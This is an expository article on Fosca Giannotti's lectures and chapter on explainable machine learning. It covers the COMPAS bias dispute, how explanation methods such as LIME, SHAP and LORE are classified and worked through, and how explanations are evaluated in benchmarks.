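# Fosca Giannotti's lectures on explainable machine learning for trustworthy AI

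## The tutorial, its students and the problem it addresses

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the workings or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti has lectured on it since at least 2019, at summer schools, at conferences and to her own students in Pisa. After a tutorial in Berlin in October 2021, she and two colleagues wrote the material up as a chapter, *Explainable for Trustworthy AI* (Giannotti, Naretto and Bodria, 2023). It is an introduction for readers who may never have tried to explain a model. The authors give reasons for wanting explanations, sort the methods that produce them, discuss how to judge the results, and ask whether it would be wiser to build readable models instead.

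Most of the systems they have in mind are classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of a fixed set of classes. The summer-school lecture slides *Explainable AI* (Giannotti and Pedreschi, 2019) give the example of a loan applicant who is 22, has an income of 800 and works as a clerk. Age, income and job are the features, the inputs the model uses, and "grant" and "deny" are the classes. A learning algorithm derives the rule that connects them from training data, which consists of past cases with known outcomes. Any regularity in those cases can end up in the rule, including an unjust one.

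A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Giannotti and Pedreschi include both models whose internals are unknown to the observer and models whose internals are known but that the observer cannot make sense of. A simple scoring formula that a bank keeps secret is a black box, but people could follow it if the bank disclosed it. A neural network with millions of weights is also a black box, and publishing the weights does little to help because the network is too complex to understand.

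### Where to draw the line

Giannotti and her co-authors define the explanation problem for systems that support human decisions as separating the algorithmic details that the decision-maker can safely ignore from the information they need to make an informed decision.

Giannotti's proposal for a research grant, reproduced in the European Union's project database CORDIS, opens with a story that fits this definition well. A wealthy man asks his bank for a credit card and gets a very low limit. The teller cannot say why. The man takes the matter up to the bank's executives and learns that an algorithm lowered his score because the former owner of his house had bad credit. The teller needed almost none of the arithmetic behind that score, but did need to know that it depended on a stranger's debts, since anyone who knew this would have had grounds to overrule the algorithm.

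The chapter ties the boundary to three concepts. Trustworthiness concerns the details the decision-maker leaves unread, because ignoring them safely means relying on them to be harmless. Comprehensibility concerns the details the decision-maker does read, which have to make sense to that person. Accountability matters because humans remain ultimately responsible for the decision, and a bank teller can hardly answer for a score without knowing the reasons for it.

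The definition considers the decision-maker but not the person the decision is about. The Pisa slides include more groups. End users ask whether the system treats them fairly and what they could do differently, engineers ask whether it works as designed, and regulators ask whether it complies with the rules. Giannotti and Pedreschi conclude that no explanation is interpretable to everyone, and the chapter keeps that conclusion. But then each reader has a different boundary, and the definition fixes none of them. It describes what an explanation should do but provides no test of whether a given explanation does it.

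Giannotti and colleagues give three reasons for wanting explanations at all:

- People find it easier to trust and use a system they can see into.
- Auditors can check whether it complies with government regulations.
- Data scientists can use the explanations to improve the model.

The last has the clearest support among the chapter's examples. One classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but in fact relied on the background, snow for wolves and grass for dogs. A test on photographs with the same backgrounds would not have revealed this. A medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others is a more serious case of the same kind. The wolf example also complicates the appeal to trust, because here a good explanation makes people trust the model less. The goal is trust in proportion to what the system can do. The final report of Giannotti's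 project, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, calls this "calibrated trust".

The 2019 slides had a longer list, which included the legal argument that the EU's data protection regulation has given individuals a right to an explanation since May 2018. The same slides, however, cite a paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi whose title states that no such right exists. The chapter refers only to compliance in general. The slides also listed insight, including the discovery of causes, which the chapter omits. The group has since returned to this goal. According to CORDIS, a follow-up grant from the 2025 call will fund the use of the group's methods in pharmacology and cancer research, where an explanation often matters more than the prediction.

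Some philosophers doubt that reasons like these make explanation a requirement. Stefan Buijsman of Delft University of Technology discusses their doubts in the next chapter of the Berlin volume, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Chetouani, Dignum and colleagues (2023). He reports Robbins's argument that an explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often evaluate a decision without being able to write down the steps for making it, as they do when they recognise objects. The credit-card story supports Buijsman, because people can see that the previous owner's debts are irrelevant without having a complete theory of creditworthiness.

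### The opening case: COMPAS

The chapter begins with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a system American courts use to score a defendant's risk of committing another offence from 1 to 10. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, developed it. Giannotti and colleagues write that the newsroom ProPublica revealed a racial bias in COMPAS, and that COMPAS predicted a higher risk for Black people because its training data was biased. ProPublica did report finding racial bias, but others dispute that finding, and ProPublica did not examine the training data.

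ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses two years of scores obtained from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and matched by name and date of birth to later criminal records. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction of higher risk. They had a full two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. The table gives the rates for the two largest groups; the top row is derived from ProPublica's counts.

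| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored as low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's charge rests on the two middle rows, which show that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe's defence rests on the bottom row. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the company's reply that similar proportions of each group labelled high-risk went on to reoffend, so a high score meant about the same thing for both. The same work concludes that both parties were right, because the error rates and the meaning of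 a high score cannot both be equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false-alarm rate is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

In Broward County, the false-alarm rate comes to 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45 per cent, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23 per cent, for white defendants. If Northpointe had made *v* and *t* identical for both groups, the difference in *p*/(1 − *p*) alone would still have made the rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

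ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reject this result in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They tried to reconstruct part of the formula from public data and found that the score does not seem to fall in a straight line with age, contrary to Northpointe's documentation. ProPublica had assumed a different relation to age. Once they subtracted the age component they had estimated, the score no longer necessarily depended on race, except through age and criminal history. They add that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm the reconstruction.

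The dispute is still open. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports, from three causal methods, that the average Black person receives a score 12 to 19 per cent higher than other people with the same characteristics. Rudin and colleagues' warning applies to such estimates: the public data lack many of the questionnaire answers that go into COMPAS, including all those on work, education and drug use, and a method may attribute a missing feature's effect to something else.

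The chapter's footnote leads to ProPublica's dataset, which is not COMPAS's training data, although *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* calls the data it analyses the "COMPAS Training Dataset". *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that the journalists built their dataset from people whom COMPAS had already scored after arrests in 2013 or 2014, whereas Northpointe first developed the instrument in 1998. The company's own manual, *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), explains how it set the weights. The score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of five items: current age, age at first arrest, and scales for past violence, past non-compliance, and problems with work and education. Each weight reflects how strongly the item was associated with new offences against persons in Northpointe's study data.

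Those data may well be biased. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, any formula fitted to arrests will reflect that difference. So the chapter's diagnosis is plausible, but neither ProPublica nor the other studies described here tested it.

COMPAS is an unusual example of the problem that Giannotti's methods address. According to its manual, it is a weighted sum, which someone could compute by hand. Rudin and colleagues point out that it came from years of sociological study, not modern machine learning. It is a black box because it is Northpointe's proprietary product. An explanation would have settled the question about age and race, but not the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. They disagree about which error rates should be equal, and the formula cannot settle that. An explanation would also help with a more ordinary danger that Rudin and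 colleagues raise: the score draws on up to 137 questionnaire items, people make mistakes typing them in, and defendants have received wrong scores because of incorrect records, with no way to correct them. A judge who could see the entries behind a score would have the kind of information that the chapter classes as need-to-know.

### The lecturers and their project

Giannotti has been professor of computer science at the Scuola Normale Superiore, a university in Pisa, since 2021. Before that she was a director of research at Italy's National Research Council, and since 1996 she has co-led the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), which the two institutions run with the University of Pisa, according to Scuola Normale Superiore's *Fosca Giannotti*. Her co-authors, Francesca Naretto and Francesco Bodria, also gave the Scuola Normale as their affiliation. Their work belongs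 to a project called "XAI", for which the European Research Council awarded Giannotti €2.5 million over five years, as KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti* announced. The proposal was to explain single decisions with logical rules and then merge many such explanations into a simple account of the whole model. By its last report, which runs to September 2025, the project had produced about 150 publications and 14 doctoral theses, and Bodria's thesis had led to one of its main methods. Giannotti and her co-authors have thus developed methods of their own in the field the chapter surveys, and they taught some of them in Berlin.

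### From Pisa to Berlin

The Berlin tutorial reworked older material. In January 2019 the group taught a tutorial at the conference of AAAI, the main American association for AI research, and that September Giannotti and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa reused much of it at a data science summer school in Pisa. Their lecture covered explanation across AI, including planning, robotics, game theory and constraint solving as well as machine learning, and ended with industrial cases such as detecting obstacles for trains and predicting flight delays. AAAI's *On Explainable AI* (2021) describes a later edition, a three-hour online tutorial that Giannotti and three others presented on 3 February 2021. One part of that edition covered knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked concepts, and another part was live coding.

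The wording was reused along with the slides. The AAAI announcement says that the future of AI lies in people collaborating with machines, which requires communication, trust, clarity and understanding. Nearly the same sentences appear in the chapter's abstract and in KDD Lab's undated lecture summary, *Explainable Machine Learning for Trustworthy AI*. The abstract also repeats the promise to focus on approaches related to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. The AAAI tutorial fulfilled that promise by covering knowledge graphs, but the chapter includes little from symbolic AI beyond logical rules and decision trees.

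Giannotti's group gave its tutorial in Berlin at the 18th European Advanced Course on AI, which ran from 11 to 15 October 2021 with human-centred AI as its theme. It was one of 23 tutorials that week. Chetouani and colleagues report in their preface that over 60 students attended in person and another 50 joined remotely. Most were doctoral students, with some master's students and postdoctoral researchers. Afterwards the organisers invited the lecturers to submit chapters, which the school's chairs and other reviewers assessed.

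Giannotti and colleagues began with what an explanation is, what forms it takes and what makes it good. They motivated these questions with cases from criminal justice, credit and health care. Then they went through the methods by type of data, taking tables before images and text. They ended each half with code, in one half for methods that explain an existing black box and in the other for models designed to be readable.

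For tabular data, the students worked with two public datasets that researchers have used for decades. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German contains records of loan applicants, and the task is to classify each applicant as a good or bad credit risk. The black box was a random forest, in which many decision trees, each a branching series of simple questions, vote on the answer. The students applied three explanation methods to it and could see how differently they described the same model. They then applied five methods to images of handwritten digits. There was no time to cover text, but the lecturers left an example in the online code.

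The code session on readable models returned to the German credit data. This was a good choice because students could compare an explanation added to an opaque forest with a transparent model they could read directly, on the same loans. The chapter describes exercises in producing explanations but none in scoring them for accuracy. At the end, students complained, among other things, about a shortage of ways to compare methods.

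### The course at the Scuola Normale

Two months after Berlin, Giannotti began teaching the subject at length at the Scuola Normale Superiore. The course, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, now runs for 30 hours and is worth three credits. Its statement of aims repeats the Berlin abstract almost word for word. The lesson register for 2021/22 lists 13 two-hour sessions, and the first six follow the tutorial's order: motivation and taxonomy, methods for black boxes, transparent models, then code for tables and images.

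The remaining seven sessions covered topics that would not fit in a single tutorial, including the symbolic approaches promised in the abstract. Riccardo Guidotti, a colleague from Pisa, spoke on counterfactuals, the small changes to an input that would have altered the decision. Zhi Chen, a doctoral student of Cynthia Rudin's at Duke University, and Chaofan Chen presented image classifiers that reason with concepts and typical examples. Francesca Toni of Imperial College lectured on explanation through argumentation, and Andrea Omicini of Bologna on combining symbolic AI with neural networks. The students gave seminars in the other three sessions.

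The course put more emphasis on practice in 2022/23. Scuola Normale Superiore's register for that year lists 14 sessions and no outside speakers. Four whole sessions were on code, and the closing seminars covered student projects instead of the assigned papers that students had worked on the year before. Giannotti opened with guidelines for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. She also added sessions on explaining a model's behaviour as a whole, on building existing knowledge into a model, and on "interactive XAI", in which a person can ask the system further questions.

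By 2025/26 the course had three ten-hour modules, according to the Scuola Normale Superiore syllabus. The first is a crash course whose five topics closely match those of the Berlin tutorial. The second covers advanced topics, such as counterfactuals, argumentation and knowledge graphs, and includes the student seminars. In the third, Roberto Pellungrini teaches the code, with four hours on tables, four on images and two on explaining whole models. The syllabus presents interactive XAI as the field's new research challenge, though Giannotti taught it on 30 January 2023 and the Pisa slides of 2019 already proposed explanation as a conversation between human and machine. The practical module still has no hours set aside for text, which the Berlin students missed for lack of time.

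Eliana Pastor's spring 2025 course at the Politecnico di Torino shared much with Giannotti's, including the split between black boxes and transparent models, counterfactuals and several of the same tools. It also lists lectures on language processing, on attention (the mechanism by which language models weigh the words around a given word) and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network that produce its output. It has laboratory sessions on explaining text classifiers and on evaluating explanations, the two things that the Berlin exercises lacked. Pastor's course carries six credits to Giannotti's three, so some of the difference is due to the extra time. The rest seems to come from what each course takes a black box to be. Most methods on the Pisa syllabus examine the model from outside, typically using tables and images, while the Turin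 lectures on attention and mechanisms start from the inner workings of a language model. Giannotti may cover some of that ground elsewhere, as the Scuola Normale now also lists her course "Responsible Generative AI".

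## How the chapter classifies explanation methods

Giannotti and colleagues classify explanation methods by three distinctions, then by data type and form of explanation. The scheme gives newcomers a quick idea of what each method offers, but several methods fit it badly.

### Three distinctions

A model is transparent by design if its structure directly shows the reasons for a decision, as a short decision tree does. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an existing black box.

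A global explanation describes the whole logic of a model and applies to every case, while a local one gives the reasons for a single decision. The chapter applies this distinction only to post-hoc methods, but transparent models allow both kinds. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a decision tree, where the whole tree is a global explanation and the path that one case follows through it is a local one. Local explanations are usually easier to produce. *The individual and social dimensions of human-centered AI* (Giannotti and Pedreschi, 2023) notes that the boundary between one decision and the other may be complex overall but simple near a single case.

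A model-agnostic method works on any type of black box, while a model-specific method works on only one type. In practice, this is the least clear of the three distinctions. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, label every method they review as one or the other. They label TREPAN, a 1996 method that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network, as model-specific, but also remark that it uses no internal information from the network, so it would work on any black box. They label layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers to score the inputs, as model-agnostic in the table for tabular data and model-specific in the table for images. Model-specific fits better, since the method needs the network's internal weights.

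### One refusal explained four ways

The chapter distinguishes four kinds of explanation for tabular data: feature importances, rules, prototypes and counterfactuals. The loan applicant from the Pisa slides, the 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan the bank's model refuses, can illustrate all four. The example reappears in the 2023 slides and in Giannotti (2023), in *The social dimensions of human-centered AI*, with a rule and two counterfactuals but no importance scores or prototype.

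To get those, we need a black box to explain. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone with an income of 900 or less, except people under 25 who are not clerks. This invented model agrees with the rule and the counterfactuals on the slide.

A **feature importance** explanation is a list of numbers, one for each feature. A positive number means the feature pushed the model towards the outcome it gave, a negative number means the feature pushed against that outcome, and zero means it made no difference. The further a number is from zero, the larger the contribution. Here the outcome is a refusal, so a positive number means the feature counted against the applicant.

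LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) obtains such numbers by experiment:

1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant.
2. It runs the black box on each copy and records the answer.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple linear model to the weighted answers and reports that model's coefficients.

The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box, in this case only around one applicant. LIME normally draws its copies at random. To keep the arithmetic short, this example instead uses every combination in which each feature either keeps its value or switches to a stand-in: age 40, income 1,500, a job other than clerk. That makes eight people, counting the applicant. The black box refuses three of them: the applicant, a 40-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and a 40-year-old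 with the same income and another job. The applicant has a weight of 1, and each switched feature halves a person's weight. With refusals coded as 1 and approvals as 0, the best-fitting linear model has the coefficients in the LIME column below.

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.15 | 0 |
| Income of 800 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Job as a clerk | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Age of 22 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
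| Total for the applicant | 0.85 | 1 |

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also explains a decision as a sum:

*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + φ₂*z*₂ + … + φ_M *z*_M

Here *M* is the number of features, *z*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is that feature's contribution, and φ₀ is a base value, normally the model's average output over the training data. For one person in the Adult census data, Bodria and colleagues report a base value of 0.18, which the contributions raise to 0.79.

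The contributions are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Calculating them for the applicant means starting from the stand-in person, whose loan the model approves, and switching the features to the applicant's values one at a time. Three features allow six orders. In five of them, the switch to an income of 800 turns an approval into a refusal, so income's contribution is 5/6, or 0.83. In the order income, age, job, the low income leads to a refusal, the age of 22 reverses it, and the job as a clerk brings it back.

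Unlike LIME's coefficients, SHAP values add up exactly to the model's output. This is one of the method's defining properties. Two more are that an absent feature gets no credit, and that a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

**Rules.** A rule has the form "premise implies outcome", where the premise is a set of conditions that must all hold. In the rule on the slides, the conditions are age at most 25, job clerk and income at most 900, and the outcome is refusal.

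This explanation comes from LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explainer), a method from the Pisa group. Like LIME, LORE creates artificial neighbours of the applicant, but it uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the most suitable. According to Bodria and colleagues, this covers the applicant's surroundings more densely and faithfully than LIME's sampling. LORE then runs the black box on the neighbours and fits a decision tree to the outputs. The applicant's path through the tree is the rule, and paths that end in the opposite decision supply the counterfactuals.

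A tree for the invented model could split on income, then age, then job, and the applicant's path would give essentially the rule on the slides. That rule lists youth among the conditions for refusal, yet LIME and SHAP both give age a negative score, meaning that youth counted in the applicant's favour. Both explanations are correct, because the rule's conditions can together be sufficient for a refusal even if one of them counts against it. The model also refuses 40-year-old clerks with an income of 800, and age is in the rule only because the tree split on it. An applicant who saw only the rule could easily conclude that the bank discriminates against the young.

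The ideal counterfactual is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The slides give two counterfactuals. One is an income above 900, and the other is an age from 17 to under 25 together with a different job. The applicant is 22, so the second requires only a change of job.

What counts as the smallest change depends on how one measures distance. Bodria and colleagues describe an influential method that searches for the altered input *x*′ with the lowest value of

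λ(*b*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises an output *b*(*x*′) that misses the desired outcome *y*′, the second penalises distance from the original input *x*, and λ sets the balance between them. The distance function *d* determines whether a slightly higher income is a smaller change than a new job. The applicant may care more about which change is possible, so a useful counterfactual should be actionable, which rules out advice to change one's age.

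A **prototype** is an example that stands for a group of similar cases. It can be a real record from the training data, the centre of a cluster of records, or an artificial record. For this applicant, it might be a 23-year-old clerk with an income of 750 whom the bank also refused. People often reason from such comparisons, but the applicant has to guess which similarities mattered.

Both the chapter and the survey recommend rules for non-experts. The loan rule is easy to read, but rules from real data can be harder. When Bodria and colleagues applied LORE to two people in the Adult data, the rules included the conditions "Race > 0.86" and "Occupation > -0.34", because the data stored categories as numbers. They consider rules, prototypes and counterfactuals the most readable kinds of explanation. Importance scores remain the most widely used, which they attribute to an early start, well-maintained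 software and speed.

### Images, text and time series

Prototypes and counterfactuals also exist for other types of data. Giannotti and Pedreschi show a photograph of a skin lesion that a model classifies as a harmless mole with 99.1 per cent confidence. The explanation consists of other images the model puts in the same class, a similar image it classifies as a cancer, and a map of the areas that matter to the classification.

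A saliency map is the counterpart of feature importance for images. It gives each pixel a score, usually shown in red if the pixel supported the classification and blue if it counted against it. Some methods, such as integrated gradients, score individual pixels. Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, gradually fades in the real one, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between that pixel's values in the real and blank images, so it can understate the importance of black pixels when the starting image is black. Other methods, such as LIME, first divide the picture into regions. LIME makes its altered copies of the image by painting over some of these regions with a neutral colour.

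Pixels mean little to people, so concept attribution measures how much something a person can name, such as stripes, influences a classification, such as "zebra". The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The user collects a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images. TCAV runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart by the network's internal activity. This yields a direction inside the network that corresponds to the concept. TCAV then measures the share of images in a class for which a small step in that direction makes the class more likely. Bodria and colleagues tried it on the class "puck", for an ice-hockey picture, and found that ice and hockey players were important concepts but cheering fans were not. The drawback is that the user has to think of the concepts in advance and find pictures of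 them.

For text, word highlighting gives each word a score. LIME can produce these scores by deleting words or replacing them with similar ones. The attention weights inside a language model can also serve as scores. For time series, such as heart-rate recordings, the characteristic explanation is the shapelet, a stretch of the series that is highly typical of one class. Highlighting and attention weights also work for time series.

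### How the scheme developed

The classification goes back to the 2018 survey, in which Guidotti and colleagues group methods first by which of four problems they solve. Model explanation means finding a readable model that imitates the whole black box, and outcome explanation means accounting for one decision. Inspection means representing some aspect of the black box's behaviour, for instance by plotting how its predictions change as one input varies. Transparent design means building a readable model from the start. Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues group the papers by the kind of explanation used, such as a tree or a set of rules, and then by the type of black box, with the type of data included only as a further label.

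The group's next survey, first posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, instead sorts methods first by type of data and then by the kind of explanation they return. Bodria and colleagues reason that people who need an explanation already know what data they have, and can then choose a kind of explanation and finally a method. The three distinctions become columns in their tables. The new survey also includes time series and graphs, whereas in 2018 the group knew of no work on data other than tables, images and text.

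Giannotti and colleagues combine the two arrangements. They separate post-hoc methods from transparent ones, then sort by type of data, then by kind of explanation. Much of their wording comes from the newer survey. Their order suits a tutorial because students can start from a dataset and see which methods are available for it. The 2018 order made it clearer what question an explanation answers. "Feature importance" describes only a form of output, which can explain either a single loan refusal or a bank's whole lending policy.

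### Methods in the wrong place

ProtoPNet is an image classifier that learns typical parts of objects from its training pictures. It compares areas of a new picture with those parts and classifies the picture by a weighted sum of the similarities. The chapter lists it among post-hoc methods, even though it explains no other model and the parts it displays are the ones it used to decide. Bodria and colleagues mark it as intrinsically explainable, which agrees with the definitions. The chapter's authors may have hesitated to do the same because they believed that fully transparent methods for images were still far off. ProtoPNet is only partly transparent, since a person can see which areas the network matched but not how it computed their similarity.

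Some of the prototype methods for tables are harder to classify. MMD-critic, for example, picks out typical records and also "criticisms", records that the typical ones represent poorly. The chapter lists it as post-hoc and the survey labels it intrinsic, but Bodria and colleagues also explain that it describes the dataset without considering the black box. Neither label fits, because the method doesn't explain an existing model or make decisions of its own. A typical record from the bank's files might show the loan applicant what the bank's customers are like, but not why the model refused the application.

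MAPLE uses a random forest to find the training cases most relevant to a decision, fits a weighted linear model to them, and returns the coefficients, much as LIME does. The chapter names it among the most popular counterfactual methods, which looks like a mistake. MAPLE returns feature importances, and the survey lists it under that heading, although one could use the coefficients to work out a change that might reverse the decision. The survey also marks MAPLE as both post-hoc and intrinsic, because it can either explain another model or make the predictions itself.

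It is doubtful whether attention weights are explanations at all. The model calculates them itself, without a separate method, but seeing them does not make the rest of its calculation readable. They are also always positive, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the result. Giannotti and colleagues acknowledge this doubt and cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. The chapter's scheme cannot record the doubt because it sorts methods by what they return, whether or not the output reflects the reasons for the decision.

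### Language models

Language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is closest to a form of explanation that Giannotti's lectures include but the chapter leaves out. Giannotti and Pedreschi include "explanation as a narrative" and explanation as a conversation in their 2023 slides, but not in their list of explanation types by data.

Written reasoning is local, since it concerns one answer. Whether it is post-hoc is harder to decide, because a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model reached its answer through the written steps. If changing a step would change the answer, the text shows part of how the model reached it. If the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote, the text is a post-hoc justification, and an unusual one because the black box itself produces it.

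Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, is easier to classify by the three distinctions than by the form of explanation. It is post-hoc, because it studies an existing network, and largely model-specific, because it depends on the network's internal structure. It can be local or global, depending on whether researchers trace one answer or work out what a component does in general. Among the forms of explanation, concept attribution comes closest, since TCAV also uses a network's internal activity, but TCAV measures how much a chosen concept matters without describing the steps of the computation. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues had a more suitable category, inspection, which they described as studying how black boxes work internally. The group dropped that category when it began to sort methods by the kind of explanation they return.

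## How to tell whether an explanation is right

LIME, SHAP and LORE each gave a different explanation for the same loan refusal. Giannotti and colleagues describe two ways to judge such explanations. Quantitative evaluation compares the explanation with the black box by calculation, and qualitative evaluation assesses how useful the explanation is to people.

### Comparing the explanation with the model

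Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the black box. LIME's linear model, with 0.5 as the cut-off for a refusal, reproduces the bank model's decisions for all eight people in the loan example, so its fidelity is 1. A cruder surrogate that refused everyone with an income of 900 or less would be wrong about the 22-year-old who earns 800 and isn't a clerk, so its fidelity would be 0.875. The chapter calculates fidelity on the cases used to train the surrogate, which makes a high score easier to get. A surrogate can also give the same outputs as the black box for different reasons. If all the clerks in the data had low incomes and nobody else did, a surrogate could use job where the black box used income, and its fidelity would still be 1.

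Stability concerns how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The chapter's formula is

*L*ₓ = max ‖*e*ₓ − *e*ₓ′‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where *x* is the case, *e*ₓ is its explanation written as a list of numbers, and *x*′ ranges over similar cases. This is the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input, so a high value means instability.

The bank's model refuses two clerks who each have an income of 800, one aged 24 and the other 25. For the 24-year-old, the SHAP values are 0.83 for income, 0.33 for the job and −0.17 for age. At 25 the exemption for young non-clerks no longer matters, so income gets 1 and the other two get 0. The distance between the two lists is 0.41. Dividing it by the difference in age gives a ratio of 0.41 if age is in years and 4.1 if it is in decades. The change in the explanation is correct, because the model treats the two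 ages differently. A method that gave everyone the same explanation would have a ratio of 0, which is a perfect score.

Deletion tests remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the black box's output changes. For feature importances, the deletion test is called faithfulness, which the group's experiments measure as the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the features' scores and the effects of removing them. For the applicant, removing a feature can mean replacing it with the stand-in value (age 40, income 1,500, another job). If the tester puts each feature back before removing the next, changing the income or the job turns the refusal into an approval, changing the age does nothing, and faithfulness is 0.94 for LIME and 0.87 for SHAP. If the tester leaves each feature out, only the first removal, income, changes the output. SHAP still scores 0.87 but LIME drops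 to 0.76, so which method scores better depends on whether the tester puts the features back.

Insertion tests work in the other direction, starting from the stand-in person and adding the applicant's features. An explanation passes the monotonicity test if the output never falls as features are added from least to most important. The applicant's SHAP values pass, since the model approves the loan until the low income is added last. But a feature that counts against an outcome should lower the output, so in a model that adds up contributions, a correct explanation will fail the test if any contribution is negative.

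For images, the tester blacks out the most important pixels first, or restores them first to a blurred picture, and tracks the classifier's accuracy. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues concede in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (2022) that a black pixel may not count as missing information. For instance, a black patch in a photograph of a skin lesion could look like a symptom.

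### The 2021 benchmark

In 2021 the Pisa group applied these measures to the Adult and German credit data. They trained three models on each dataset: a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees. They explained the decisions with LIME, SHAP, LORE and ANCHOR. ANCHOR looks for a rule under which the decision stays the same when the other features change. The group averaged fidelity and faithfulness over 50 test records and stability over 30.

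The table shows Bodria and colleagues' results for XGBoost on the German data, taken from the 2023 journal version. The fidelity and instability figures are the same as in 2021.

| | LIME | SHAP | ANCHOR | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (higher is better) | 0.999 | 0.821 | 0.802 | 0.982 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 26 | 38 | 121 | 726 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.16 | 0.44 | – | – |
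| Running time in seconds | 0.03 | 0.002 | 2 | 4 |

SHAP's fidelity is not comparable with that of LIME or LORE, because SHAP does not train a surrogate. For their survey, Bodria and colleagues trained an extra classifier on the sum of each person's SHAP values and scored that classifier. Exact SHAP values add up to the model's output, apart from a constant, so a good classifier trained on the sum should match the black box every time. Any mismatch must come from the extra classifier or from approximations in calculating the values. Bodria and colleagues nevertheless suggest that SHAP may be bad at explaining CatBoost models, because its scores on them were low. They also state that fidelity is above 90 per cent for all the methods, although their table has values as low as 0.61.

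The stability figures are even harder to interpret. LIME returns weights and LORE returns a rule, and the distance between two rules depends on how one turns them into numbers. The group has read these figures in opposite ways. In the journal version, a high value means instability, and no method is remarkably stable. Naretto and colleagues print the same figures and formula but state that higher is better, call LORE's stability "extremely good", and conclude that rule-based methods perform best on tabular data. By the formula, LORE was the least stable method for all three models on the German data. They had expected the opposite, because LORE generates its artificial neighbours less randomly than LIME does.

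No method passed the monotonicity test. The test may be at fault, because the German data have 20 features and most applicants probably have some that count against the model's decision. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, found that rankings by monotonicity did not correlate with rankings by any other faithfulness measure.

In the table, LIME is ahead on fidelity and stability, and SHAP is ahead on faithfulness and speed. These are different properties, so the benchmark has no overall winner. Bodria and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no objective measure can select the best explainer. Researchers can test explainers on artificial problems where they know the right explanation, but an explainer that does well on those may not do well on real data, where the right explanation is unknown.

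### The students' complaints

In their conclusion, Giannotti and colleagues report four main complaints from the students in Berlin. The methods were slow. They required many assumptions, such as how many artificial neighbours to generate, what kind of surrogate to fit and how finely to divide the input. There were few ways to compare explanations or check them against the black box, which Giannotti and colleagues say alarms many researchers. Finally, most methods were for tables and images, while text, time series and graphs were neglected.

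The speed problem was already partly solved. In the group's tests with XGBoost on the Adult data, LORE took 50 seconds per explanation, while SHAP took 0.2 seconds. SHAP has a fast version, TreeSHAP, but it works only on tree-based models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that LIME is slower than TreeSHAP because it has to sample data and fit a new model for each case.

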